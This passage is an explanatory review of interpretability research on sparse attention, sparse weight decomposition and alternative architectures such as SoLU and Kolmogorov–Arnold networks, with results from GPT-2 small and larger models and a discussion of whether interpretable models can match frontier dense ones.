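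Circuit tracing shows that one feature influences another but not which attention heads carry the influence. Sparse attention also makes those heads easier to find. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 small. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small" in the sparse version, compared with more than forty in the original. Finding the heads behind a whole graph took minutes in the sparse version instead of hours. The researchers didn't repeat this on OLMo-7B because training the transcoders would have taken too much compute.

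The method leaves the MLP blocks dense, so it simplifies how information moves between tokens but not how the model processes that information at each token.

### Splitting existing weights into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a way to get sparse weights with less compute. They replace each matrix in a trained model with two sparse matrices whose product is close to the original. This creates new units between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate these units like any other component.

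Researchers converted all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights, and compared the result with a model trained from scratch to be equally sparse.

| Method | Training text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Conversion and retraining | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

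Conversion with retraining matched sparse training while using less than 1% as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, IOI and completing Python documentation, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the model didn't depend on them. The search method may be at fault rather than the model. Yan and colleagues ranked components by a gradient estimate, and Gao and colleagues had found that this kind of ranking gives much larger circuits than a trained mask.

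The converted model is also far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest ones: about a third of its weights are nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000. Yan and colleagues tested the method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, where it needed fewer edges than a transcoder of equal accuracy, but they replaced only one matrix in that test. Errors add up when every matrix is replaced, as the loss of 3.90 in GPT-2 small shows, so it's unclear how well the method would work on an entire 27-billion-parameter model.

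Both kinds of conversion also involve retraining, and a retrained model can predict text as well as the original while using different circuits, so explaining it doesn't necessarily explain the original. This wouldn't matter if developers released the sparse version instead of the original.

### Other designs

Restricting one part of a model can move the complexity elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function called SoLU, which makes the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others. More neurons then respond to only one concept each, but the suppressed neurons still carry a mixture of features at low strength, and a later rescaling step can amplify these features again.

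Kolmogorov–Arnold networks change the design more radically by learning a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Researchers can plot each curve or approximate it with a formula. These networks have helped recover known equations in physics, but Barez and colleagues write that nobody has convincingly shown that the approach works at the scale of large language models.

### Whether interpretable models can catch up

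The main objection to training models this way is that they may never match the best dense models. Gao and colleagues agree about models trained from scratch with sparse weights, writing that these are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" and that using the method to explain a whole frontier model would be infeasible. In a later note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

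Gao and colleagues hope to learn from sparse models what to look for in dense ones. If both kinds use the same basic circuits, a catalogue of the circuits in a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 could guide searches in much larger models. As evidence, they report that the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models. This is weak evidence because some tokens are hard for any model to predict, whatever its circuits. Both kinds also fail on long nested lists, which is more specific evidence but only one case.

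They also propose explaining only part of a frontier model's behavior by bridging a sparse model to it on a narrow set of prompts, such as ones involving deception or refusal. This would take much less compute than covering everything the frontier model can do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

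The conversion methods have made the first of these suggestions more plausible. Draye and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model close to its original performance, so a model can have interpretable attention without becoming much weaker. But no one has yet made both the attention and the weights sparse in a model that size, and the best models are far larger.

Even a sparse model that matched the best dense ones might be hard to understand. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post about the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours to be extremely large even if the method scales well, and think researchers may need AI to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable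 models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no training method could make the circuits small without losing the ability.
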